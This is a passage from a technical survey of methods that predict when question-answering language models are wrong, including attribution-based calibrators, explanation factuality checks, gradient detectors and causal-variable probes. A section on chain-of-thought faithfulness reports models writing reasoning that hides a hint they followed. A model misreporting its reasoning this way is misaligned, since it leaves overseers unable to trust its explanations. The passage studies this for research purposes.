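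Their main interest was in improving the base model. They had language models write new questions and answers that differed from those in SQuAD, called counterfactuals, and trained further versions of the base model on both. For each version, they compared a calibrator that used only the probability of the answer with one that used the SHAP features. The table shows the area under the curve, apparently the same coverage-F1 area, for the original model and for one trained on counterfactuals from a language model called Flan-UL2:

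| Dataset | Original model, probability | Original model, SHAP features | Retrained model, probability | Retrained model, SHAP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 68.5 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

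For the original model, the SHAP features helped on all six datasets, and the gain of 15.8 points on SQuAD-Adv is close to the 12.0 points that ShapCal gained over MaxProb in the earlier work. The gain on TriviaQA was much larger than before (13.5 points instead of 1.5). But this model was weaker on TriviaQA than Ye and Durrett's, with an F1 of 47.7 compared with 62.1, and its probability predicted its errors much less well.

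Sachdeva and colleagues confirm that the full feature set is useful on more datasets. They had no baseline equivalent to BowProp or the Kamath calibrator, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from attributions rather than any other features in the SHAP calibrator.

Retraining the base model removed most of the SHAP features' advantage on ordinary datasets. The average advantage over the five datasets other than SQuAD-Adv fell from 6.3 points with the original model to 1.5 with the retrained model in the table, and was between 0.3 and 2.1 points with three other retrained models. On SQuAD-Adv, the advantage was still at least 10 points with every model. A base model with better probabilities apparently left less for the other features to correct on ordinary questions, but not on adversarial ones.

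This makes it risky to apply the original figures to current language models, which have far broader training than a RoBERTa model that has seen only SQuAD questions. Their errors on ordinary questions may resemble those of the retrained models, and attributions would then add little. There appears to be no published replication of LimeCal or ShapCal on a 2025 or 2026 language model that would test this or show whether the adversarial gain persists.

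## Written explanations as calibration features

A language model can also explain its answer in writing. This works through any interface that returns text and takes one longer response, whereas LimeCal needs 2,048 extra runs of the base model. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether such explanations help a calibrator. Much stronger models have long since replaced their main base model, OpenAI's InstructGPT (text-davinci-001), so the figures are of historical interest.

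### Factuality and consistency

The prompt contains worked examples with explanations placed either before the answer (explain-first) or after it (answer-first). The model follows the same order, so its explanation can affect its answer only in the explain-first order.

An explanation is factual if the passage supports it, and consistent if the answer follows from it. When asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has, the model explained that "Seito Shokun!" has 64, but the passage gives that number for a different title, so the explanation is not factual. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808 but answered Atzerodt, so the explanation is not consistent.

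The tests covered 250 examples from each of three datasets:

- **Synthetic questions** come with eight short sentences, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle". The question might be who hangs out with a student, and exactly one person fits.
- **Adversarial HotpotQA** gives the model two paragraphs that it needs and two misleading ones. Ye and Durrett chose questions so that InstructGPT, without explanations, got half of them right.
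- **e-SNLI** is a natural language inference dataset with explanations written by people.

A program checked the synthetic explanations, and the researchers checked the others by hand. The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the share of examples in which the explanation was factual and the answer was right, or the explanation was nonfactual and the answer was wrong.

| Model and order | Right answers | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
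|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic questions* | | | | |
| OPT, explain first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| OPT, answer first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3, explain first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3, answer first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 |
| InstructGPT, explain first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| text-davinci-002, explain first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
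| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| *Adversarial HotpotQA* | | | | |
| InstructGPT, explain first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |

On e-SNLI, 98.8% of explanations were consistent. The researchers did not judge factuality there because the explanations often rely on outside knowledge.

On adversarial HotpotQA, when the explanation came before the answer, the percentages work out to 51 nonfactual explanations out of 250, 48 of them with wrong answers. A nonfactual explanation was a very good sign of an error. A factual one was much weaker evidence that the answer was right, because 47 of the 95 wrong answers had factual explanations. Only 22 explanations overall were inconsistent, so at least 25 wrong answers had explanations that were both factual and consistent.

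The synthetic questions show why factuality and consistency should be checked together. Only one person fits each question, so an answer must be right if its explanation is both factual and consistent. When InstructGPT answered first, its explanations were nearly always consistent, and factuality matched correctness 89.6% of the time. When it explained first, it often stated two true facts that did not lead to its answer, and the match fell to 66.5%. Reversing the explanation's two sentences in the explain-first order raised consistency to 97.6% and the match to 97.2%.

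Ye and Durrett used whether an explanation was factual to correct answers as well as judge them. For each synthetic question, a program went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers and chose the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### Word overlap as a feature

Natural text rarely allows such an exact check, so the researchers approximated factuality by counting shared words. For a sentence $s$ of the explanation and the paragraphs $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the passage, the sentence score $o(s)$ and the score $v$ of the whole explanation are

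$$o(s) = \max_{k} \frac{\text{tokens of } s \text{ found in } d_k}{\text{tokens of } s}, \qquad v = \min_{s} o(s)$$

Each sentence's score is the share of its tokens that occur in the best-matching paragraph. The explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one false sentence makes the whole explanation nonfactual. This feature requires the model's explanation, whereas overlap between the question and the passage can be computed before the model answers.

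Suppose the question is when the founder of the Harlow Gazette moved to Leeds, and the passage has three one-sentence paragraphs: "Ruth Bell founded the Harlow Gazette", "Ruth Bell moved to Leeds in 1902" and "Ruth Dean moved to Leeds in 1911". The first sentence of the explanation copies the first paragraph and scores 1. Here are four possible second sentences:

| Second sentence of the explanation | True? | Score |
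|---|---|---|
| Ruth Bell moved to Leeds in 1902 | Yes | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Ruth Bell moved to Leeds in 1911 | No | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| The founder moved to Leeds in 1902 | Yes | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Bell settled there in 1902 | Yes | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The false sentence loses only one token and scores higher than two true ones. The score works best when the model copies its facts nearly word for word, as the prompts encouraged InstructGPT to do. Ye and Durrett call it a weak signal and suggest that a good entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, could replace it.

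### Results for InstructGPT

The calibrator is a linear model of the probabilities $p$ and the overlap score $v$:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

For question answering, the calibrator can train on very few labeled answers because it only has to learn how to weight the answer's probability and the overlap. The researchers trained calibrators only for InstructGPT, so there are no comparable results for the other three models.

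The table shows the area under the coverage curve on adversarial HotpotQA, computed with accuracy instead of F1. The labeled examples always include the six in the prompt.

| Order and features | Labeled examples | Area |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, probability | 6 | 59.6 |
| Explain first, probability | 6 | 64.4 |
| Explain first, probability and overlap | 32 | 66.0 |
| Explain first, probability and overlap | 64 | 68.8 |
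| Explain first, probability and a RoBERTa representation of the text | 64 | 66.1 |
| Answer first, probability | 6 | 58.4 |
| Answer first, probability and overlap | 64 | 62.6 |

The fair comparison is between rows with the same order. Rescaling a single probability does not change the ranking, so a calibrator that used only the probability could not beat the probability-only rows except by reversing the ranking. With 64 examples, overlap added 4.4 points in the explain-first order and 4.2 in the answer-first order. The 9.2-point gap between the first row and the best one also includes the effect of explanations on the answers, because explaining first raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 58.2%. With 32 examples, overlap added only 1.6 points, well below the standard deviation of 3.9 between trials.

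On e-SNLI, the calibrator can change the predicted label, so the measure is accuracy. With 128 labeled examples, it reached 68.5% with the overlap between explanation and premise as a feature, and 65.4% with probabilities alone. With 32 examples, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 64.2% and 64.4% respectively. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap does not really measure factuality. The calibrator might instead have learned that explanations for one label tend to repeat more of the premise than explanations for another.

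All the calibrators were trained and tested on the same dataset, and none had a control like BowProp. A feature such as the length of the explanation might provide some of the same gain.

### Confidence from stable explanations

A different approach is to generate several explanations and see whether they lead to the same answer. In 2023, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) measured how well a model's explanations agreed across paraphrases of a question or across repeated samples. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, turned stability into a confidence score for the answer:

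1. Sample five explanations $e_1, \dots, e_5$ for the question $q$.
2. Ask the model whether the question entails each explanation, and record the probability $\rho_n$ that it does.
3. Add each explanation to the question and record the probability of every possible answer.
4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a high $\rho_n$:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid q) = \sum_{n} \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_m \rho_m}\; p(a \mid q, e_n)$$

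For example, if two explanations have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the probabilities of an answer given those explanations are 0.8 and 0.2, the answer's confidence is 0.65. A simple average would give 0.50.

The table shows the average AUROC on five multiple-choice datasets, which did not supply passages:

| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability without an explanation | 0.742 | 0.797 |
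| Agreement among five sampled answers with reasoning | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Stable explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 |

For GPT-3.5, self-consistency, which counts how often sampled answers agree, achieved most of the gain that stable explanations made over token probability. The entailment check contributed little. In the paper's ablation, it raised average AUROC across datasets from 0.805 with equal weights to 0.811. On CommonsenseQA, which has short questions, token probability did slightly better than stable explanations (0.793 versus 0.779). The stable explanations method trains no calibrator, so it cannot overfit to one source of questions, but every answer requires several model calls.

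More recent methods reuse reasoning that the model has already written. *TrAC* (2026) trains a predictor that combines the result of prompting the model for its answer again after one finished chain of reasoning with the uncertainty of the tokens in that chain. Across five benchmarks and three model families, it outperformed self-consistency with eight samples. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) measures how often a model reproduces its answer when it continues from part of its earlier reasoning. This measure had the best AUROC in 15 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, typically about 0.7.

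That 0.7 is not comparable with the 0.8 in the table, because it was computed only from pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), for example, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.799 over all pairs of answers but only 0.583 within a question, since about 99% of the pairs were answers to different questions. The score mostly separated easy questions from hard ones. That helps a calibrator that sees one answer per question and has to decide which to withhold, but it is weak evidence about whether the reasoning exposed the error.

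Several other 2026 papers bear on what makes a probability baseline fair. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once a model's reasoning has named an answer, the probability of repeating that answer is heavily biased. An explanation feature can then look good merely because the baseline is weak. A stronger baseline uses the uncertainty of all the tokens in the reasoning, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found strongly predictive of correctness in mathematics and logic. Even this baseline needs a control for the length of the reasoning, which *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns can be mistaken for a signal about correctness.

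### Checking each step of the reasoning

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a modern version of the factuality and consistency tests. Its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers a question in steps. A larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, then judges whether the context supports each step, whether the step fits the ones before it, and whether it helps establish the answer.

The system works in two stages. A small network first produces a confidence score from the base model's hidden states. A calibrator then adjusts this score using the judge's verdicts, token uncertainty and other statistics of the reasoning. The network trained on HotpotQA, and the other three datasets below were new to it:

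| Measure | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probability of the answer | 0.533 | 0.445 | 0.429 | 0.513 |
| AUROC, best earlier method using model internals | 0.749 | 0.624 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| AUROC, ChainUQ | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.658 |
| Brier score, first-stage score rescaled alone | 0.157 | 0.224 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
| Brier score, with the reasoning features | 0.049 | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.148 |

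The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

The AUROC gains over answer probability are large, but they appear to come from the hidden-state network rather than the judged steps. The reasoning features instead affect the Brier scores, which fell by two thirds on HotpotQA but hardly at all on StrategyQA.

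Two details make these gains hard to interpret. The same judge that assessed the steps also labeled the answers as right or wrong, so its mistakes could make the features look more accurate than they are. The researchers also tuned the calibrator, the part that uses the explanation, on validation data from each target dataset, so the out-of-domain results apply only to the first stage.

### Whether written reasons are faithful

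The main objection to these features is that a written explanation may not describe what produced the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a mathematics question. When given a hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a convincing derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

Other measurements also show that models often fail to acknowledge hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time. It also reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the models' thinking texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A calibrator that receives only the visible answer would miss much of this evidence. Acknowledgment can also depend on the kind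 of hint. According to figures cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Models are also poor at describing how much they depend on their inputs. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld one input, such as an image, from ten vision-language models and asked the models whether restoring it would change their answer. In 78 of 80 settings, answers changed more often than the models predicted. The median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on every task, but the median actual rate was 70.1% on one task.

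Researchers disagree about how to test faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against testing self-explanations by deleting words and checking whether the answer changes, partly because a language model can respond differently to the same input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and argues that self-explanations do. An explanation can pass this test while leaving out some causes of the answer.

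As with attributions, a calibrator can use an unfaithful explanation if its faults correlate with wrong answers. For example, InstructGPT's answer-first explanations could not have influenced its answers, but on the synthetic questions they indicated errors better than its explain-first explanations did. When a model explains a wrong answer it has already given, it has to misstate something to support that answer, and the misstatement is detectable whatever caused the error.

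Human labels of faithfulness support this reply to a limited extent. Angdembay and colleagues analyzed 1,303 chains of reasoning by four models, which people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful:

| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

Answers were wrong 69% of the time when the reasoning was unfaithful and 29% of the time when it was faithful. But more than half of the wrong answers came with faithful reasoning, in which the written explanation contained the model's mistake. Human labels of faithfulness would predict errors with an AUROC of only about 0.66. A language model judge that rated unfaithfulness without seeing the reference answer did about as well (0.68).

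The judge was worse at recognizing unfaithfulness itself when the answer was wrong (0.68) than when it was right (0.83). On wrong answers, no automatic metric detectably distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning. A count of the steps that did not follow from the question and the earlier steps scored 0.52. Its modest success on right answers (0.62) came largely from the length of the reasoning, since using the share of unsupported steps instead did no better than chance. Support checks may therefore find some errors, but they do not reliably show how the model reached them.

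### When support is a misleading signal

An explanation's support can fail to predict whether the answer is right, since right answers can have unsupported explanations and wrong answers can have supported ones.

*PageRecall* (2026) provides evidence of the first problem from a system that answers questions about scientific papers and cites pages. A model checked whether the cited pages supported each answer. Among multiple-choice answers, 15 of the 16 unsupported ones were right, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones. Withholding every unsupported multiple-choice answer would have cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%, since a blank counted as wrong. Among free-form answers, the supported ones were right more often, at 8 of 14 compared with 5 of 12. These samples are small, and the check applied to answers rather than explanations. A model trained on a paper can answer correctly without the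 cited page, which may be why support mattered less here than it did for InstructGPT on adversarial HotpotQA.

A support check can also fail because it compares a claim with too little of the text. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), 230 claims in human-written logical arguments did not follow from the premises cited for them, but 191 of these followed from the full set of premises. Similarly, the overlap score compares each sentence with one paragraph at a time, so it penalizes a sentence that correctly combines two. This is why "The founder moved to Leeds in 1902" scored only 0.71.

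The second problem is more serious for protection against misleading passages. If the third paragraph in the Leeds example read "Ruth Bell moved to Leeds in 1911", the wrong explanation would match it word for word, score 1.00, and be consistent with the wrong answer. A better entailment model would not help, because the passage supports the claim. Sampling more explanations might not help either, since they could all repeat the same false sentence and make the answer look stable.

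AddSent passages are less difficult in this respect, because the added sentence does not contradict the correct answer. To support "Central Park" as the ABC division that handles domestic television distribution, an explanation has to misreport a sentence about NBC and foreign distribution. A careful factuality check could catch this error, but a word-overlap score might barely drop, because the explanation "Central Park handles domestic television distribution" shares five of its six words with the added sentence.

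No published study appears to measure how well explanation features detect wrong answers when a passage explicitly states the wrong answer. The closest evidence is a limitation acknowledged in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025), which trains small models to check whether a text supports an answer. These models do not look for contradictions within the text, so they could miss the conflict in a passage that contains both the true and the false statement.

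## Attribution features that need the model's weights

Developers who have a model's weights can compute attributions from gradients, or change the model's internal states and record how the answer changes. Gradients usually take far less computation than LimeCal's thousands of runs on masked inputs. But anyone with the weights can also use attention and hidden states, so gradient attributions are worth computing only if they outperform those features as well as the answer probabilities.

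### Integrated gradients on closed-book questions

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model's answer was wrong, and compared four kinds of input to the classifiers. The six language models were base models, two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

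The models answered closed-book questions from TriviaQA and from three sets about capitals, company founders and people's birthplaces. Each set had between 7,000 and 10,000 questions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, and this rule agreed with the majority of three human judges on 98 of 100 answers. Accuracy ranged from 6% on birthplaces to 67% on TriviaQA, both for Falcon-40B.

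All four inputs describe the moment when the model generates its first token:

- **Softmax probabilities:** the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
- **Integrated gradients:** one attribution for each token in the question, computed in 50 steps from a baseline of zeros.
- **Attention:** the attention scores in the last layer.
- **Activations:** the output of the last layer's fully connected part, the processing step that follows attention.

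Snyder and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each type of input, using 80% of the questions. The classifier for integrated gradients was a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, because the number of attributions depends on the length of the question. The other classifiers were small networks with one hidden layer.

They expected a model to depend on a few important words when it was right and on many words when it was wrong, but this pattern did not hold in general. The attributions for wrong answers were slightly more spread out on TriviaQA, but less spread out on the other three datasets. Two of Falcon-40B's answers did fit the pattern. It correctly answered that the resort town of Sliema is on Malta, and the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead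 of William Wallace, and the attributions were spread over the whole question.

The table shows the AUROC of each classifier, averaged over the six models:

| Input | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Activations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

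Attributions had a lower AUROC than the output probabilities in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. A classifier that used all four inputs was no better than the classifiers that used them separately, though Snyder and colleagues note that its mixed design may have been harder to train.

These results are weaker evidence against attributions than they appear. About 96% of the responses began with a line break, so the attributions mostly describe why the model started a new line, not why it chose "Malta". The other inputs came from the same position, but a hidden state there can already contain information about the upcoming answer. Snyder and colleagues also tried the last token and combinations of all the tokens, but the results did not meaningfully improve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists choosing which output to explain as an open problem in applying attributions to language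 models.

On capitals, five of the six models had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.43, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance with about 2,000 test questions. Reversing the ranking for OPT-6.7B would raise its AUROC from 0.34 to 0.66, almost equal to the 0.67 from softmax probabilities. The attributions therefore seem to have been related to correctness in some way that the classifier failed to learn. The paper treats these scores as no better than chance.

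The setup also lacked most of what made LimeCal effective. It kept only the magnitude of each token's attribution, not its sign, and did not group tokens by part of speech. It also had no passage, so it could not include the kind of misleading sentence that gave LimeCal its largest gain.

*DioR* (2025) also used the spread of integrated gradients to judge, before LLaMA2-7B generated any text, whether it could answer a question. The paper reports that its early detector is effective, but the mixed results from Snyder and colleagues are a reason to test such a detector on each new type of question. Attention also requires much less computation, and detectors built on attention alone, such as the one Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, need no gradients.

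### Gradient and Shapley methods in 2026

Some recent detectors use gradients without measuring how much each word contributed to the answer. *Grad Detect* (2026) computes gradients in each layer for labeled examples and averages them separately for correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals. It then compares the gradients for a new response with these averages, which takes one forward and one backward pass. The paper reports a gain of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence baselines. This shows that gradients can contain useful information about errors, but not that knowing which words mattered would help predict them.

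*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses gradients to reduce the number of queries a detector needs. With Llama, exact selection gave an AUROC of 0.931, and gradient-based selection gave 0.928 with 45% fewer queries. With Mistral, AUROC fell more, from 0.850 to 0.809. These figures compare versions of one detector, so they measure how well gradient-based selection replaces exact selection, not how much gradients improve error prediction beyond answer probabilities.

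*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty about an answer among the ambiguous phrases in the input. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible clarifications. The Shapley value of a phrase measures how much clarifying it would reduce the uncertainty. These values could help a system decide what to ask the user, but a model can also be wrong when the question is clear.

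According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the repeated calculations of integrated gradients also require too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Using attributions to train the base model

Developers with access to the weights can also try to make the base model's probabilities more reliable. Li, Hu and Chen (2022) did this in *Calibration Meets Explanation* by using attributions while training BERT and RoBERTa. Their method, CME, has no calibrator and adds no computation after training.

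They reasoned that if a model has found strong evidence for an answer, some of the words should have high attributions. If no word does, the model should not be confident. To get the attribution of a word, CME multiplies an attention weight from the second-to-last layer by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It then takes absolute values and applies a softmax, so that the attributions for each example add up to 1. Each example gets the score

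$$t(x_i) = \lVert a_i \rVert_2 \; c_i$$

where $a_i$ is the list of attributions and $c_i$ is the model's confidence. The norm $\lVert a_i \rVert_2$ is larger when the attributions are concentrated on a few words. CME compares each example $i$ that the model gets wrong with each example $j$ in the same batch that it gets right, and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classify}} + \lambda \sum_{i \text{ wrong},\; j \text{ right}} \max\bigl(0,\; t(x_i) - t(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

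Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose both examples have a norm of 0.5, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in the wrong answer and 0.7 in the right one. The scores are 0.45 and 0.35, so the penalty is 0.01 before weighting by $\lambda$. The penalty is zero if the confidence in the wrong answer falls to 0.7.

Li and colleagues tested CME on natural language inference, paraphrase detection and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. None of these tasks is question answering with a passage. For each task, they trained on one dataset and also tested on a second one that was out-of-domain for the base model. They report the expected calibration error before and after temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single fitted number. The table shows the errors for RoBERTa, in percent:

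| Dataset | Ordinary training | CME | Ordinary, after scaling | CME, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In-domain* | | | | |
| SNLI (inference) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| SWAG (continuation) | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| *Out-of-domain* | | | | |
| MNLI (inference) | 3.62 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| TPPDB (paraphrase) | 9.55 | 9.26 | 7.86 | 1.71 |
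| HellaSWAG (continuation) | 11.93 | 9.01 | 11.22 | 1.44 |

CME reduced the error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except QQP after scaling. On the two hardest out-of-domain datasets, CME did little by itself, and a rival method based on data augmentation had much lower errors before scaling (3.94 on TPPDB and 2.40 on HellaSWAG). Combining CME with temperature scaling produced the large improvement. The results for BERT were similar, with the error on HellaSWAG falling from 11.64 to 2.11 after scaling.

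Li and colleagues do not report a ranking measure such as AUROC, so it is unclear whether CME also makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. They chose not to compare CME with Ye and Durrett's calibrator because the calibrator's attributions take so much computation.

It is also unclear how much the attributions contribute. Applying a softmax to small numbers makes them almost equal. If one word out of 30 has an attribution of 0.5 and the others have 0, the norm after the softmax is 0.184, compared with 0.183 if all 30 are the same. Unless the gradients are large, the penalty therefore depends almost entirely on confidence and the length of the text. The main results don't include a version of CME with equal attributions for every word, which would show whether the explanation matters, as BowProp does for LimeCal.

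### Causal variables inside the model

Masking a word shows how an answer depends on the input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead studied how answers depend on intermediate results inside the model, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The method starts with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. When the task is to name the country a city is in, the model might first retrieve the country and then write it in the required format. The country is then a causal variable, an intermediate result that determines the answer. To find where the model stores it, Huang and colleagues swap parts of hidden states between prompts:

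1. Run the model on two prompts, for example one about Paris and one about Kyoto.
2. Pick a layer and a token, and replace part of the hidden state for Paris with the same part of the hidden state for Kyoto.
3. Let the model finish the prompt about Paris. If that part stores the country, the answer should change from France to Japan.

The swapped part is a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the hidden state. If the matrix $Q$ defines these directions, the new state is

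$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{Paris}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{Kyoto}}$$

The $Q^\top Q$ term brings in the part from Kyoto, and the other term keeps the rest of the state for Paris. Training on 10,000 prompt pairs adjusts $Q$ until the swaps change the answers as predicted. The best location for a city's country was the last token of the city's name, in layers 13 and 14 of 32.

Once they have found the variable, they can use it to judge a new answer, a method they call counterfactual simulation. They take the variable's value from the new prompt and insert it into $k$ other prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the share of these prompts on which the model now gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt:

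$$f = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer to the new prompt and $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer to prompt $i$ after the swap. The two should match if the answer came from the variable, but not if it came from something else in the prompt, such as a country mentioned in an example. In principle, a model that has stored the wrong country for a city could still get a high score, because the wrong country would transfer just as reliably.

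Unlike the other calibrators in this field, counterfactual simulation needs no wrong answers for training, but it needs $k$ extra runs for each new answer. Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less computation but was usually less accurate. It trains a linear classifier to identify the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's highest probability as the score.

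They compared these methods with confidence scores and with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. The test sets had equal numbers of each. The table shows the AUROC on familiar prompts, using the best version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation:

| Task | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
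| Which of two names occurs only once? | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Which country is a city in? | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Obeying an order to ignore Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |

On familiar prompts, the causal method had no consistent advantage over an ordinary probe. It did slightly worse than confidence on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects and share only their multiple-choice format. The causal variable could therefore represent only the position of the chosen option, not the reasoning behind it.

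The differences were larger when the researchers changed the prompts without changing the task. They tried two changes per task, and counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. The table shows seven of them. It includes a probe on the causal variable, which differs from the ordinary probe only in where it gets its input:

| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
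|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Cities: another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

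The confidence column shows the best of four scores for each test. A different score did best on different tests, so the column makes confidence look better than it would in practice.

In the first four rows, moving the probe to the causal variable raised its AUROC by 0.06 to 0.20. This is good evidence that the location matters, since both probes were trained on labels for the same answers. In the last three rows, the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so the two probes and their results are nearly the same.

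In a further test on cities, confidence predicted the model's errors less well when prompts were less familiar. Each prompt began with two examples about cities in the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's performance fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

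These conditions are easier than moving from TriviaQA to HotpotQA, where the questions change. In every test, the model had to solve the same task in the same way, and only irrelevant parts of the prompt differed. The researchers deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, so the results may exaggerate how much an ordinary change of wording degrades confidence.

The MMLU test with a misleading option is the closest of these to an adversarial passage. Huang and colleagues added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to questions whose correct answer was not A, and accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Counterfactual simulation beat confidence by 0.04, a much smaller gain than on names or prices.

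They mention SQuAD-Adv as a possible application but did not test it. Someone would first have to find the variable that determines which part of the passage the model takes its answer from. Even then, a misled model might apply its normal mechanism to the wrong sentence, and the wrong location would transfer to other prompts just as well as the right one would. Counterfactual simulation is therefore better suited to errors in which the normal mechanism breaks down.

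The method also takes a lot of computation on larger models. Llama-2-13B gave similar results on cities (0.877, compared with 0.649 for confidence), but the researchers did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason.

### Attribution graphs for reasoning steps

Counterfactual simulation requires a hypothesis about the mechanism. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on general statistics of the model's computation. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges individual steps of written reasoning, such as "7 × 14 = 98", rather than final answers. None of its tasks involves finding an answer in a passage.

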